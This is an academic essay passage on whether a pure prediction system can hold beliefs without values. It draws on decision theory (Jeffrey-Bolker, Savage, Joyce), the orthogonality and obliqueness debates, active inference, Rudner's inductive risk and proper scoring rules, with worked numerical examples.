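Designers can avoid the problem by replacing "harm" with something measurable, such as deaths or hospital admissions. But in choosing what to measure, they judge which features of the world matter, and any list they choose may omit the next unfamiliar kind of harm. Deaths and hospital admissions, for example, would not capture what worries critics of the grief drug.

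A verdict on the drug therefore requires value judgements, moral or otherwise, from the designers, the users or the people whose opinions they choose to follow. This is the best case for the view that description depends on evaluation, but it doesn't show that the predictor fails to understand the dispute. The predictor could report how people would divide, which features of grief each side would cite and how opinion would shift if the drug dulled memory. A well-informed person who hasn't made up their mind can do the same, and we wouldn't call them unintelligent for being undecided.

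### "Intelligent" as a thick concept

Some philosophers and AI researchers think "intelligent" is itself a thick concept. *Making Intelligence* (2022) calls it a term of praise that also purports to describe people's abilities, and compares it to "healthy", which describes an organism's condition and evaluates it as good. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, extend the point to artificial general intelligence, arguing that people disagree about how to define it because they disagree about what is valuable.

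Proposed definitions of general intelligence contain value judgements. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work", which gives less weight to work that nobody pays for. To pass Mustafa Suleyman's test for a related idea, "artificial capable intelligence", a machine must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to go into an average American home and make coffee. A system that only outputs probabilities would fail the coffee test, and whether that matters depends on how much one values physical skill compared with knowledge. Even a test based on the abilities of a well-educated adult reflects a view about which abilities are worth having.

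Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, goes further and treats general intelligence as a "thick evaluation" of how a system behaves in a particular situation, rather than a capacity it has across situations. On this view, a predictor might be intelligent when answering medical questions but not when looking after a child. This fits everyday speech, but it makes the word "general" hard to explain, since a system that does well in thousands of unrelated situations presumably has something that explains its success in all of them.

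Klotz also doubts that general intelligence helps a species survive. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, about 1,500 times as long as humans have existed. Whether or not the comparison is persuasive, people can call a species intelligent and still ask whether intelligence has done it any good. The word "intelligent" is therefore only limited praise, just as a person can call a remark rude and still think it was justified.

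If "intelligent" is a thick concept, then anyone who calls a predictor intelligent is evaluating it, but it doesn't follow that the predictor itself makes evaluations. A forester who calls an oak healthy is judging its condition by a standard, even though the oak can't judge anything.

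## The case that beliefs and values cannot be separated within an agent

An observer may be able to describe values without holding them, but an agent has values of its own, and it can be hard to separate these from its beliefs. Suppose an investor keeps all her savings in government bonds. She may think a stock-market crash is likely, or she may think it unlikely but dread it. She would buy the same bonds either way. Some AI researchers take such cases to show that probability and value are aspects of the same thing. If they are right, the idea of a system with beliefs and no values may not make sense.

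### Trading probability for utility

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, gives each act a score. If P(w) is the agent's probability for a state of the world w, and U(a, w) is how good act a would turn out to be in that state, the score of a is

Σ P(w) · U(a, w),

and the agent picks the act with the highest score. Only the products matter, so one can raise a probability and lower the matching utilities without affecting any choice. Let P′ be another set of probabilities, none of them zero, and replace every utility by

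U′(a, w) = U(a, w) · P(w) / P′(w).

Multiplying by P′ to get the new score cancels the P′ underneath, so every act keeps its old score.

Suppose two states each have probability 0.5. Act A has utility 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, and act B has utility 4 in both, so their expected utilities are 5 and 4. If the probabilities change to 0.8 and 0.2, the expected utilities stay the same when the utilities in the first state are multiplied by 0.625 and those in the second by 2.5. A then has utility 6.25 in the first state and 0 in the second, and B has 2.5 and 10. A's expected utility is 0.8 × 6.25 = 5, and B's is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.

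Derivatives traders make this exchange between probabilities and values every day. They price contracts with "risk-neutral" probabilities, which overstate the chance of bad markets, so they don't have to account separately for investors minding losses more in those markets. The exchange also works on AIXI, whose formula has separate factors for prediction and value, but nobody could recover that division from AIXI's behavior.

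### Jeffrey and Bolker's version

The example has an odd feature, which is that B's payment of 4 becomes worth four times as much in the second state as in the first. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory of decision, published in 1965, makes the exchange look less contrived. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, Jeffrey doesn't separate states from outcomes. Agents have beliefs and desires about the same things, namely propositions such as "it rains this weekend". The desirability of a proposition X is the average desirability of the different ways X₁, X₂, … in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if X is true:

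Des(X) = Σ Des(Xᵢ) · P(Xᵢ | X).

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which preferences fit this equation. They don't determine the probabilities. If P and Des represent an agent's preferences, then so do

P′(X) = P(X) · (c·Des(X) + d)

Des′(X) = (a·Des(X) + b) / (c·Des(X) + d),

on the condition that ad − bc is positive and that c·Des(X) + d is positive for every X the agent thinks possible. (It must also equal 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true, so that the probabilities still add up to 1.)

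Suppose an agent gives a dry weekend a probability of 0.4 and a desirability of 0.6, and a wet weekend a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of −0.4. If a, c and d are 1 and b is 0, the dry weekend's probability becomes 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 and its desirability becomes 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. The wet weekend's become 0.36 and about −0.67. All the agent's preferences stay the same, including its preference for dry weather. But the agent thinks rain is more likely than not under the first description and less likely than not under the second.

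The AI researcher Abram Demski, who credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant, gives this a geometric reading. Each proposition X becomes an arrow from the origin to the point (P(X), P(X) × Des(X)), so the arrow's slope is the proposition's desirability. If two propositions can't both be true, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows. In the example, the transformation moves the tip of the dry arrow sideways from (0.4, 0.24) to (0.64, 0.24), and the tip of the wet arrow from (0.6, −0.24) to (0.36, −0.24). Preference depends only on which arrow lies anticlockwise of which. Stretching, slanting or turning the whole picture doesn't change that, provided all the arrows stay on one side of some line through the origin. On this reading, "probability" is whichever direction someone chose as the horizontal axis.

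This freedom is limited because probabilities cannot be negative. If a flood had a desirability of −3, the transformation above would give it a negative probability, so c would have to be smaller. If outcomes could be both good and bad without limit, c would have to be zero, and the probabilities would be unique. In the geometry of Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, the measures that could serve as the agent's probabilities would then span one dimension instead of two.

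The second description can also contain strange beliefs. Demski imagines a traveller who must go left or right without knowing which of two worlds she is in. In the first world, the left path is worth 1 and the right path −1. In the second, left is worth −0.5 and right 0.5. She gives each of the four combinations of world and path a probability of 0.25, so her choice is no evidence of which world she is in. After the transformation with c = 0.5, the first world has a probability of 0.67 if she goes left but 0.29 if she goes right. She still goes left, but on this description she treats her choice as evidence of where she is. Someone who knows that which world she is in was settled before she chose would reject the description, but this knowledge is itself a belief, and it can't be inferred from her preferences alone.

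### Ways to make the probabilities unique

Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is the best known among economists, did derive a single set of probabilities from preferences, by assuming that an outcome is equally good in every state. This assumption rules out the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the first example, because with those probabilities a payment of 4 would be worth 2.5 in one state and 10 in the other.

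The assumption fits ordinary life poorly. Lemonade, for example, is better on a hot day than on a cold one. A decision theorist can redescribe the outcome as "lemonade in hot weather", but Savage also requires the agent to have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that produces "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold.

The agent who chooses between A and B prefers 10 to 4 and 4 to nothing in both states, as Savage requires, but the rescaled utilities represent those preferences equally well. Savage excludes this second description only by looking for utilities that are the same in every state. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* makes the more general point that probabilities that are unique under one rule for combining them with utilities are not unique if the rule can vary too. For instance, one could multiply every probability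 by ten and adjust the rule to match.

Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, calls it "wrong-headed" to reduce the laws of rational belief to the laws of rational desire. He starts instead with two separate rankings of propositions, one by how much the agent would like them to be true and one by how confident it is that they are. If the agent in the weekend example is more confident of rain than of dry weather, the second description is false. With enough confidence comparisons, including comparisons with series of coin tosses, only one set of probabilities remains, and the utilities are fixed except for their unit and zero point. A later paper, *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, also obtains unique probabilities from the two rankings together.

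Joyce assumes the separation he was supposed to prove, but the opposing argument also assumes something, namely that an agent's beliefs are nothing more than its pattern of preferences. There is little reason to accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that even Savage's unique probabilities might not be the agent's actual beliefs, though they may be the best explanation of its preferences. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that theorems of this type can't establish what degrees of belief are. The investor with the bonds can say how likely she thinks a crash is, and if she is honest, we learn her degree of belief, which we couldn't determine from her purchases.

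### The obliqueness thesis

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues more broadly that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that thought doesn't change. Taylor is arguing against the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Taylor also rejects the opposite "diagonal" view, that goals converge as intelligence grows, and thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones.

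One argument is that perfect probabilistic reasoning takes far too much computation for any real agent, so real agents have rough beliefs and inconsistent preferences, which they tend to repair as they get smarter. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a preferred drink. After three swaps they have the original drink again and are three pence poorer. A more intelligent person would notice this and change at least one of the preferences, so intelligence does affect values. But changing any of the three would stop the loss, and intelligence doesn't determine which drink should come first. On this argument, intelligence constrains the form of an agent's values much more than their content.

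Taylor's second argument uses logical induction, a method that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016 for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a betting market in which computer programs trade shares in statements. A share pays out if a proof turns up, and its price is the statement's probability. Programs that bet well grow richer and have more influence on prices. The prices of statements that can never be proved or refuted depend partly on how the market began, but they too shift over time to fit with the other prices.

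Taylor suggests adding symbols to the language to represent how good various outcomes are. The market would then revise its value judgements along with everything else, without treating any of them as fixed.

This is a fair picture of how a thoughtful person's values change, but the market includes values only because Taylor added symbols for them. Without these symbols, logical induction estimates which statements are true and has no preference about any outcome. The rule that gives influence to successful bettors is an epistemic standard. A trading program might gain influence and then use it for some other end, which is the same worry Christiano raised about Solomonoff induction. Logical induction is much too slow to be practical, but it is a theory of prediction for reasoners that can't compute everything. It therefore supports the case for a pure predictor in a way that Solomonoff's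 method, which assumes unlimited computation, could not.

The argument from changes of ontology is stronger. An ontology is an account of what exists, and a goal has to be expressed in terms of one. Someone may care about remaining the same person and think that this means keeping the same atoms. Then they learn that physics does not distinguish between atoms of the same kind in the same state, so "the same atoms" no longer refers to anything worth protecting. They have to change the goal or translate it into the new ontology. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for doing this translation, and concludes that learning more about the world distorts values. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on these questions, replied that the lack of a method so far is very weak evidence that none exists.

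Either way, the argument applies only to a system with a goal that a new ontology could disturb. A predictor that learned new physics would have to reinterpret some of its questions, such as whether a patient who has been frozen and revived "survived". Its designers might then have to decide again which features of survival matter to them, but the predictor would have no goal of its own to revise.

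Defenders of orthogonality have an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asks what would happen if aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. Taylor accepts this but observes that the example replaces a love of paperclips with an unusual belief about aliens, which again exchanges a value for a belief. That is a good point about agents, but for a predictor the example shows that a given plan would produce the same number of paperclips whether one loves paperclips, wants the money or wants neither.

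*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) goes further than Taylor. It accepts that a highly intelligent machine devoted to paperclips could exist, but argues that such a goal would not survive training, self-modification and competition. The machine would have to keep working out what "paperclip" meant in each new theory of physics it discovered. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would avoid this extra work, and the essay expects them to win over time.

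A commenter replied that ants do very well by being closely adapted to their surroundings, and that swarms of simple, fast-breeding programs might beat a few clever ones. The essay concedes that a machine with a foolish goal might win early and make its victory permanent. It also says that some findings would count against its view, for example if capable models kept their literal training targets through large changes of ontology. Its weakest point is that it doesn't estimate how much computing power translation would take. Keeping track of what counts as a paperclip might take a trivial share of the computing power of a machine that can run an economy.

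The selection argument is about agents that compete and rewrite themselves. It would not apply to a predictor trained under consequence invariance, because the effects of its forecasts would not influence its training.

### Preferences written as predictions

Neuroscience provides another reason to think that beliefs and values are one thing. According to predictive processing, a theory of brain function, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its model of the world. LessWrong's *Predictive Processing* describes active inference as a generalisation of this theory that includes action. A creature can reduce a mismatch between prediction and sensation by revising the prediction or by changing the world to fit it. For example, a person whose brain predicts the feel of a cup in her hand can make the prediction come true by reaching for the cup.

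The underlying principle, according to Kiverstein and colleagues, is that organisms act to keep themselves in the states they expect to be in, by minimising a quantity called free energy. Free energy is an upper limit on surprise, which is known in machine learning as log loss.

Preferences enter the model as prior expectations. Suppose an animal's model gives being fed a probability of 0.9 and being hungry 0.1, because fed is how animals of its kind usually are. If it goes foraging, it has a 0.7 chance of ending up fed, and if it stays put, 0.1. Measured against the prior, the expected surprise of foraging is

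−0.7 · ln 0.9 − 0.3 · ln 0.1 ≈ 0.76,

while that of staying put is about 2.08. So the animal forages. (The full theory also favours actions that reduce uncertainty.) An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would make the same choice if it valued each outcome at the logarithm of its prior probability. This is why Daniel Yon and colleagues could write in 2020, in a passage that Vogt quotes in lecture slides on belief and desire, that on this theory goals, drives and desires are "reduced to predictions".

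An obvious objection is that a creature that wanted only to avoid surprise should find an empty, dark room and stay there. It could predict the darkness with certainty, so its surprise would be zero. On a street where eight sights are equally likely, its surprise at each glance would be ln 8, or about 2.1.

Karl Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered this dark-room problem in a 2012 article written as a conversation. They argued that surprise depends on the creature's model. An animal that evolved to expect light, food and company finds a dark, empty room very surprising. If its model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the rest equally among the eight sights, its surprise is 4.6 at every moment in the room and still about 2.1 in the street, so it leaves the room.

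The philosopher Colin Klein thinks the problem is still serious. In *What Do Predictive Coders Want?* (2018), Klein argues that solutions based on predictive processing either don't fit the evidence or require an impractical amount of computation. Klein thinks the free energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised model.

Another objection is that the reply merely relabels desire. The reply works only because the model contains the right expectations, and an expectation of food that gets an animal out of a dark room has the same function as a desire for food.

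The foraging example supports this second objection. To choose between foraging and staying put, the animal needs two different probabilities of being fed in the room, an accurate forecast of 0.1 and a prior of 0.9. If somebody removed all the food from the area, the forecast for foraging should fall to nearly zero, but the prior should stay at 0.9 and keep the animal searching. The forecast differs from the prior as a surveyor's drawing of a house differs from an architect's, even if the two drawings look identical. When the house doesn't match the drawing, the surveyor corrects the drawing, while the architect has the builders correct the house.

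In *On Goal-Models* (2026), which draws on predictive processing, Richard Ngo tentatively proposes that a goal-model is the same type of thing as a model of the world, but represents how an agent wants the world to be. On this view, beliefs and goals can share a format, and perhaps much of the same machinery, without being the same state.

One might instead merge beliefs and values by treating a desire as a belief that something would be good. David Lewis argued in 1988 that decision theory rules this out. Suppose the strength of Ana's desire to take a job always equals her probability that taking it would be good. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of taking the job is the same as its desirability on the assumption that she takes it. So her probability that the job is good must also be the same with or without that assumption. Say she gives "I take it" and "it is good" a probability of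 0.5 each and regards them as independent. Then she learns that at least one of them is true, which leaves three equally likely cases. The job is good in two of the three, so her probability that it is good is 2/3. But she takes the job in only two of the cases, and it is good in one of those, so on the assumption that she takes it the probability is 1/2. The strength of her desire therefore can't always equal her probability that the job is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics have found versions of the equation that this proof doesn't rule out, and others say that the proof relies on a false assumption.

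### A forecaster that states its probabilities

An agent's choices alone can't show what it believes, because different utilities can make up for different probabilities. An agent that assigns two states probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 chooses exactly as one that assigns them 0.8 and 0.2 and has suitably rescaled utilities. A pure predictor outputs its probabilities, so nobody has to infer them from choices. Two forecasters who announced those figures would be easy to tell apart over many similar cases, because the first state would occur about half the time if one were right and about four-fifths of the time if the other were.

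A person who is indifferent between all outcomes is something like a pure predictor, and decision theorists have already considered this case. Savage defined the more probable of two events as the one an agent would rather stake a prize on. A person who didn't care about prizes would have no such preference, so Savage needed an axiom that every agent prefers something to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that completely indifferent people, if they exist, could surely still think one event likelier than another. If so, the axiom reflects a limit of Savage's method of measuring beliefs and doesn't show that beliefs need preferences.

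We can still describe the predictor as an agent by treating each forecast as an act and its score as the payoff. Beliefs and payoffs can then be exchanged for each other again, since a forecaster that secretly believed 0.8 but had suitably distorted payoffs would also announce 0.5. But we do not have to posit this secret belief, and people who use the forecast can test the announced figure. Kiverstein and colleagues caution against reading too much into such redescriptions. The mathematics of active inference applies even to two swinging pendulums that fall into step, as if each were inferring the state of the other. They regard this as only a description, and distinguish it from a system that selects its actions by their expected free energy.

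The prior is a harder problem. If two theories fit every observation anyone could make, no evidence can correct the weights a predictor gives them, and one might say that the weights express how much it cares about the world each theory describes. This reading makes sense for an agent, because the weights influence what it does on behalf of those worlds, but a predictor doesn't act on behalf of any world. Its weights come from a preference for simple theories, so the value judgement the argument shows to be necessary is an epistemic standard.

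Language models are a harder case, since the text they produce becomes part of their later input. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a 2024 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Kulveit says that people who describe language models as simulators or predictive systems have largely reinvented ideas from active inference. *A Case for LLMs as Self Predictors* treats the models as seeking to minimise prediction error, and interprets their output text and its consequences as actions that close a feedback loop with their surroundings.

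Whether this makes a model an agent depends on whether it corrects a mismatch by changing its prediction or by changing what it predicts. While a base model trains on a fixed collection of text, it can reduce its errors only by changing its predictions, because it can't change the text. In use, it can write text that is easy for it to predict, but this alone doesn't show that it writes the text for that reason. Training that instead rewards a model for the results of its output can give it expectations that work like the animal's 0.9.

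The exchange between beliefs and values matters again once someone builds an agent around a predictor. Suppose one guardrail estimates the risk of harm accurately and blocks any answer above 10 per cent, while another doubles every estimate and blocks above 20 per cent. They block the same answers. An inspector who saw only which answers got through could not tell whether the second guardrail overestimated the risk or applied a stricter standard for harm. The inspector would need to see the probabilities and the threshold separately.

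## Does measuring predictive error involve judging which errors matter?

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can estimate how probable a hypothesis is without also judging how probable it must be before anyone acts on it. The same argument now applies to machine learning. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, held that they can't, because a scientist's decision to accept or reject a hypothesis already depends on how bad a mistake would be.

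### Rudner's threshold

Scientists choose their topics for personal or social reasons, but Rudner thought this already familiar point too weak to settle anything, because an opponent can reply that such choices come before the inquiry starts. His own argument concerns how scientists use evidence to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so accepting one means deciding that it is probable enough. Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, and most people would want to be much surer of the first.

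The costs determine the threshold. Let a be the cost of accepting a false hypothesis and b the cost of rejecting a true one. If the hypothesis has probability p, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · a, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p · b. Accepting is therefore better when

p > a / (a + b).

The probability threshold for acceptance is 0.99 if false acceptance is 99 times as bad as false rejection, and 0.5 if the two are equally bad. A probability of 0.9 might then be enough for the buckles but not for the drug.

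Statistical customs can hide this choice. Researchers commonly test hypotheses at the 5 per cent or 1 per cent level, which limits how often they reject a true hypothesis. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that these levels are customary and that there is "nothing sacred" about them. He also thought it would be instructive to know how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever framed the question that way.

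### Reporting the probability instead

The obvious way out is for scientists to stop accepting hypotheses. Jeffrey (1956) argued for this in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, using the example of a batch of polio vaccine. Suppose tests give a probability of 0.98 that the batch contains no active virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate a child may need 0.999, while a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey may need only 0.95. Accepting the hypothesis would mislead the doctor, and rejecting it would mislead the vet. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone whose decision needs less. A law of physics bears on far more decisions than a batch of vaccine does, so no single threshold could suit them all. Jeffrey concluded that scientists who want to do good should not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the 0.98 and let the doctor and the vet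 decide.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.98 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.98, and needs a threshold for accepting it. Jeffrey answered that it is no more a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities than to accept any others.

Jeffrey was more cautious about having solved the problem than later writers often suggest. Sterkenburg points out in *Values in Machine Learning* that Jeffrey wrote only that we "seem to have been driven" to this view, and saw great difficulties with it. One was that the view doesn't resemble ordinary science, since a textbook on electrodynamics lists Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

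Jeffrey's answer works better for a machine than for a scientist. A predictor can calculate 0.98 and output it without a separate step of accepting anything, just as a thermometer can display 20 degrees without a judgement that 20 is certain enough. Rudner's objection still applies to the people who build and use the predictor, because the figure may be a poor approximation to the ideal posterior and they have to decide whether it is good enough.

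Even the format of the answer can require such a decision. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's objection by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. A scientist who advises a government has to put a private opinion into some public form, and every form loses some of that opinion's content. The Scientist AI's designers face a small version of this problem, because the predictor reports each probability with a fixed number of binary digits. With eight digits, the smallest risk it can report is 1 in 256, so a risk of 1 in 10,000 would look about 39 times as large as it is. That error hardly matters for rain but matters a great deal for a vaccine that millions of people will receive, so the designers have to decide how many digits are enough.

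### Errors inside the inquiry

*Inductive risk and values in science* (Douglas, 2000) extends Rudner's argument from the final decision about a hypothesis to earlier stages of research. Douglas argues that scientists face inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, throughout their work. In studies of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, gives rats cancer, pathologists have to decide whether borderline slides of liver tissue show tumours, and they do so before a statistician calculates any probability. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours leads to more false alarms, while leaving them out leads to more missed dangers.

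A predictor trained on the pathologists' labels would inherit their choices. Contextualization reduces the problem, because the data would record only that a certain pathologist called a slide cancerous, and the predictor could learn how readily that pathologist does so. But the software that prepares the data also has to enter some measurements as facts, which the predictor then treats as certain. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors at this stage. The designers have to decide how reliable an instrument must be before its readings count as facts. Recording a source as a communication act by default sets a cautious threshold of the kind Rudner described, but it is the designers who choose it.

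In *Values in Science*, Douglas distinguishes direct from indirect roles for values. Values play a direct role when they count as reasons for a claim, as when a company concludes that its product is safe because it wants to sell the product. They play an indirect role when they affect only how much evidence is enough to accept a claim. The forecaster who announced a 0.6 chance of rain to keep Ben dry gave values a direct role. The Scientist AI's training is meant to rule out the direct role, but values still play an indirect role in how the data is prepared.

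Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* applies inductive risk to machine learning. A program that detects people in images might be acceptable at 70 per cent accuracy if it switches on office lights, but not if it stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. The paper's main example is COMPAS, a program that American judges use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 COMPAS scores and found that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants.

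Even accurate probabilities can lead to different error rates in different groups. Suppose a program puts everyone's risk of reoffending at either 0.6 or 0.2, and both figures are exactly right in two groups of 100 people. In the first group, 50 people get the higher score, and 20 of them don't reoffend. In total, 60 people in this group don't reoffend, so a court that detains everyone with the higher score wrongly detains a third of them. In the second group, only 20 people get the higher score, and eight of them don't reoffend. The court therefore wrongly detains eight of the 72 people who don't reoffend, or one in nine. Equalising the two rates would require using different thresholds for the two groups or changing the scores so that they're no longer accurate.

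A defender of the pure predictor can say that the court made the harmful decision and the program only estimated the risks. Johnson allows, for the sake of argument, that assigning probabilities to a fixed body of evidence might be free of values, but she replies that most machine-learning programs go on to classify people or automate decisions, and that risk scores influence judges even when they have the final say. This is a strong objection to calling programs like COMPAS neutral. It does not apply to a system built only to estimate probabilities, unless values also affect how it learns to estimate them.

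### Doubling the weight of one class

Designers could introduce values into training through the loss. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that log likelihood (in effect, log loss) gives a classifier no preference, but that artificially doubling the weight of one class gives it one.

Suppose 40 per cent of patients with a certain scan have cancer. Under ordinary log loss, the best forecast is 0.4. If engineers double the penalty for errors on the patients with cancer, the upward pushes on the forecast q become twice as strong, and they balance the downward pushes when

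2 × 0.4 / q = 0.6 / (1 − q),

which gives q = 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57. A doctor who operates whenever cancer is more likely than not would now operate on these patients, even though most of them don't have it. The doubled loss is no longer a proper scoring rule, since the true probability no longer gets the best expected score.

LawZero has identified a real difference, but the word "preference" could mislead. The classifier's training penalises a missed cancer more than a false alarm, which is a judgement about errors rather than a preference for a world with more cancer. The distortion is also reversible, because anyone who knows about the doubling can recover the true probability by calculating q/(2 − q), which turns 0.57 back into 0.4.

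Weighting errors by the type of scan doesn't bias the forecast the way weighting them by the diagnosis does. If the engineers double the penalty on every scan of this type, whether or not the patient has cancer, the incentives to forecast higher and lower both double, so the best forecast stays at 0.4. The doubled penalty still reflects the engineers' judgement that these scans matter more than others.

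### The choice among proper scoring rules

Ordinary log loss treats cancer and its absence alike, but so do many other scoring rules. One is the Brier score, which is also proper. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.4 scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't.

The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mix of simple decision problems. Imagine many people who use the same forecast q, each with a threshold t. They act if q is above t, as Ana takes her umbrella when the chance of rain is above 0.2. Put the costs on a common scale, so that acting needlessly costs t and failing to act when the event happens costs 1 − t. If the event happens, everyone whose threshold is above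 q has failed to act. If it doesn't, everyone whose threshold is below q has acted for nothing. Adding up their losses gives

loss if the event happens = ∫ (1 − t) · w(t) dt, from t = q to 1,

loss if it does not happen = ∫ t · w(t) dt, from t = 0 to q,

where w(t) is the weight that the rule gives to people with threshold t.

Setting w(t) = 2 for every threshold gives (1 − q)² and q², which is the Brier score. Setting w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)) gives −ln q and −ln(1 − q), which is log loss. The Brier score therefore weights all thresholds equally, while log loss gives thresholds of 0.01 and 0.99 each about 25 times the weight of 0.5. In effect, log loss gives more weight to errors that matter to people who have to act on small risks or who need near certainty.

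Nobody has to have intended this weighting, since log loss has mathematical advantages that don't depend on which thresholds people use. The log losses on the words of a sentence add up to the log loss on the whole sentence, so the total is the same whether a model forecasts the words one at a time or all together. When an event has more than two possible outcomes, log loss is also the only proper scoring rule, apart from changes of scale, that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. These are good reasons to train a language model with log loss, but they don't imply that a threshold of 0.01 deserves more weight than one of 0.5.

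### Choosing between two tests

These weights matter only when the predictor can't learn the true probability of every case, because forecasting the true probabilities minimises the expected value of every proper score.

Suppose half the patients who come to a clinic with a certain fever have an infection, and a small predictor can use only one of two tests. Test A divides the patients into halves with infection rates of 0.3 and 0.7. Test B picks out 13 per cent of patients, none of whom are infected, and leaves the other 87 per cent with an infection rate of 0.5/0.87, or about 0.57.

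Without either test, the predictor would give everyone a probability of 0.5, which has an average Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of one bit. Using either test reduces both scores.

| Test | Resulting forecasts | Reduction in Brier score | Reduction in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.040 | 0.119 bits |
| B | 0 or 0.57 | 0.037 | 0.144 bits |

Training on the Brier score therefore favours test A, while training on log loss favours test B. Both rules are proper, so neither distorts the predictor's reported probabilities, but they produce predictors with different information about the patients.

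Schervish's result explains the disagreement. A nurse who gives out a cheap and harmless medicine might treat anyone whose risk is above 0.1. Test A is useless to her because the risks it gives, 0.3 and 0.7, are both above 0.1, so she would treat everyone. Test B spares 13 patients in every hundred a medicine they don't need. A surgeon who operates when infection is more likely than not would make 50 mistakes per hundred patients without a test, 37 with test B and 30 with test A. Test B is better for thresholds below about 0.41, and test A is better between 0.41 and 0.7. Neither test helps above 0.7.

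If one test were at least as good as the other at every threshold, every proper scoring rule would score it at least as well. The rules can rank the tests differently only where the people who use the forecasts would also have conflicting interests. If the predictor can use both tests, this conflict disappears, because its best forecast under either rule is the true rate for each combination of results.

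LawZero's formal requirement, set out by Bengio and colleagues, is that the training objective reach zero only at the Bayesian posterior. One could build such an objective from either log loss or the Brier score, so the requirement doesn't settle which to use. More computing power would bring predictors trained either way closer to the posterior, but they would make different errors along the way, and a real system never fully reaches it.

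Bengio and colleagues also treat confident answers that the posterior doesn't support as especially worrying. At one setting of their definition, a predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 0.95 when the posterior probability is below 0.9. An answer of 0.96 when the posterior is 0.85 counts as a failure, but 0.61 when the posterior is 0.5 does not, although both are off by 0.11. Treating these errors differently is sensible for a guardrail, but it involves judging which errors matter.

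### How much each example counts

Most training gives every example the same weight, which gives more total weight to topics that people write about more. If a body of text contains a million pages about football and a hundred about a rare disease, small improvements on football reduce the total loss more than large improvements on the disease. A model with limited capacity will therefore learn more about football, even though nobody decided that it was ten thousand times as important.

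Engineers can correct for this by giving the medical pages extra weight. As with the scans, this won't distort any forecast as long as they weight by subject and not by answer. The Scientist AI's designers plan something similar for questions about harm. But there may be no neutral weighting, since equal weight per page, per subject and per reader would produce three different models.

### Priors and the choice of machine

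Before there are any data to weigh, a predictor needs a prior. Carnap's search for an algorithm to choose hypotheses led in 1952 to a whole family of methods, which differ in a number λ that sets how slowly one learns from experience. If a drug has worked for k of n patients, the probability that it will work for the next one is

(k + λ/2) / (n + λ).

Suppose the drug has worked for three of four patients. With λ = 2 the probability is 0.67, and with λ = 20 it is 0.54. A doctor who needs at least 0.6 would use the drug in the first case but not in the second. After 300 successes in 400 patients, the two methods give 0.75 and 0.74, so the choice of method hardly matters. Jeffrey noted that Carnap regarded choosing a method as a practical decision, and saw that this decision might raise the question of values again.

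Solomonoff's method requires a similar choice, of which computer to use when measuring the length of programs. On the computer imagined earlier, the program for counting in twos took 20 bits and the polynomial that continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58 took 50. On another computer with that polynomial built in, counting in twos might take 30 bits and the polynomial only 10. The next number would then be about a million times as likely to be 58 as 10.

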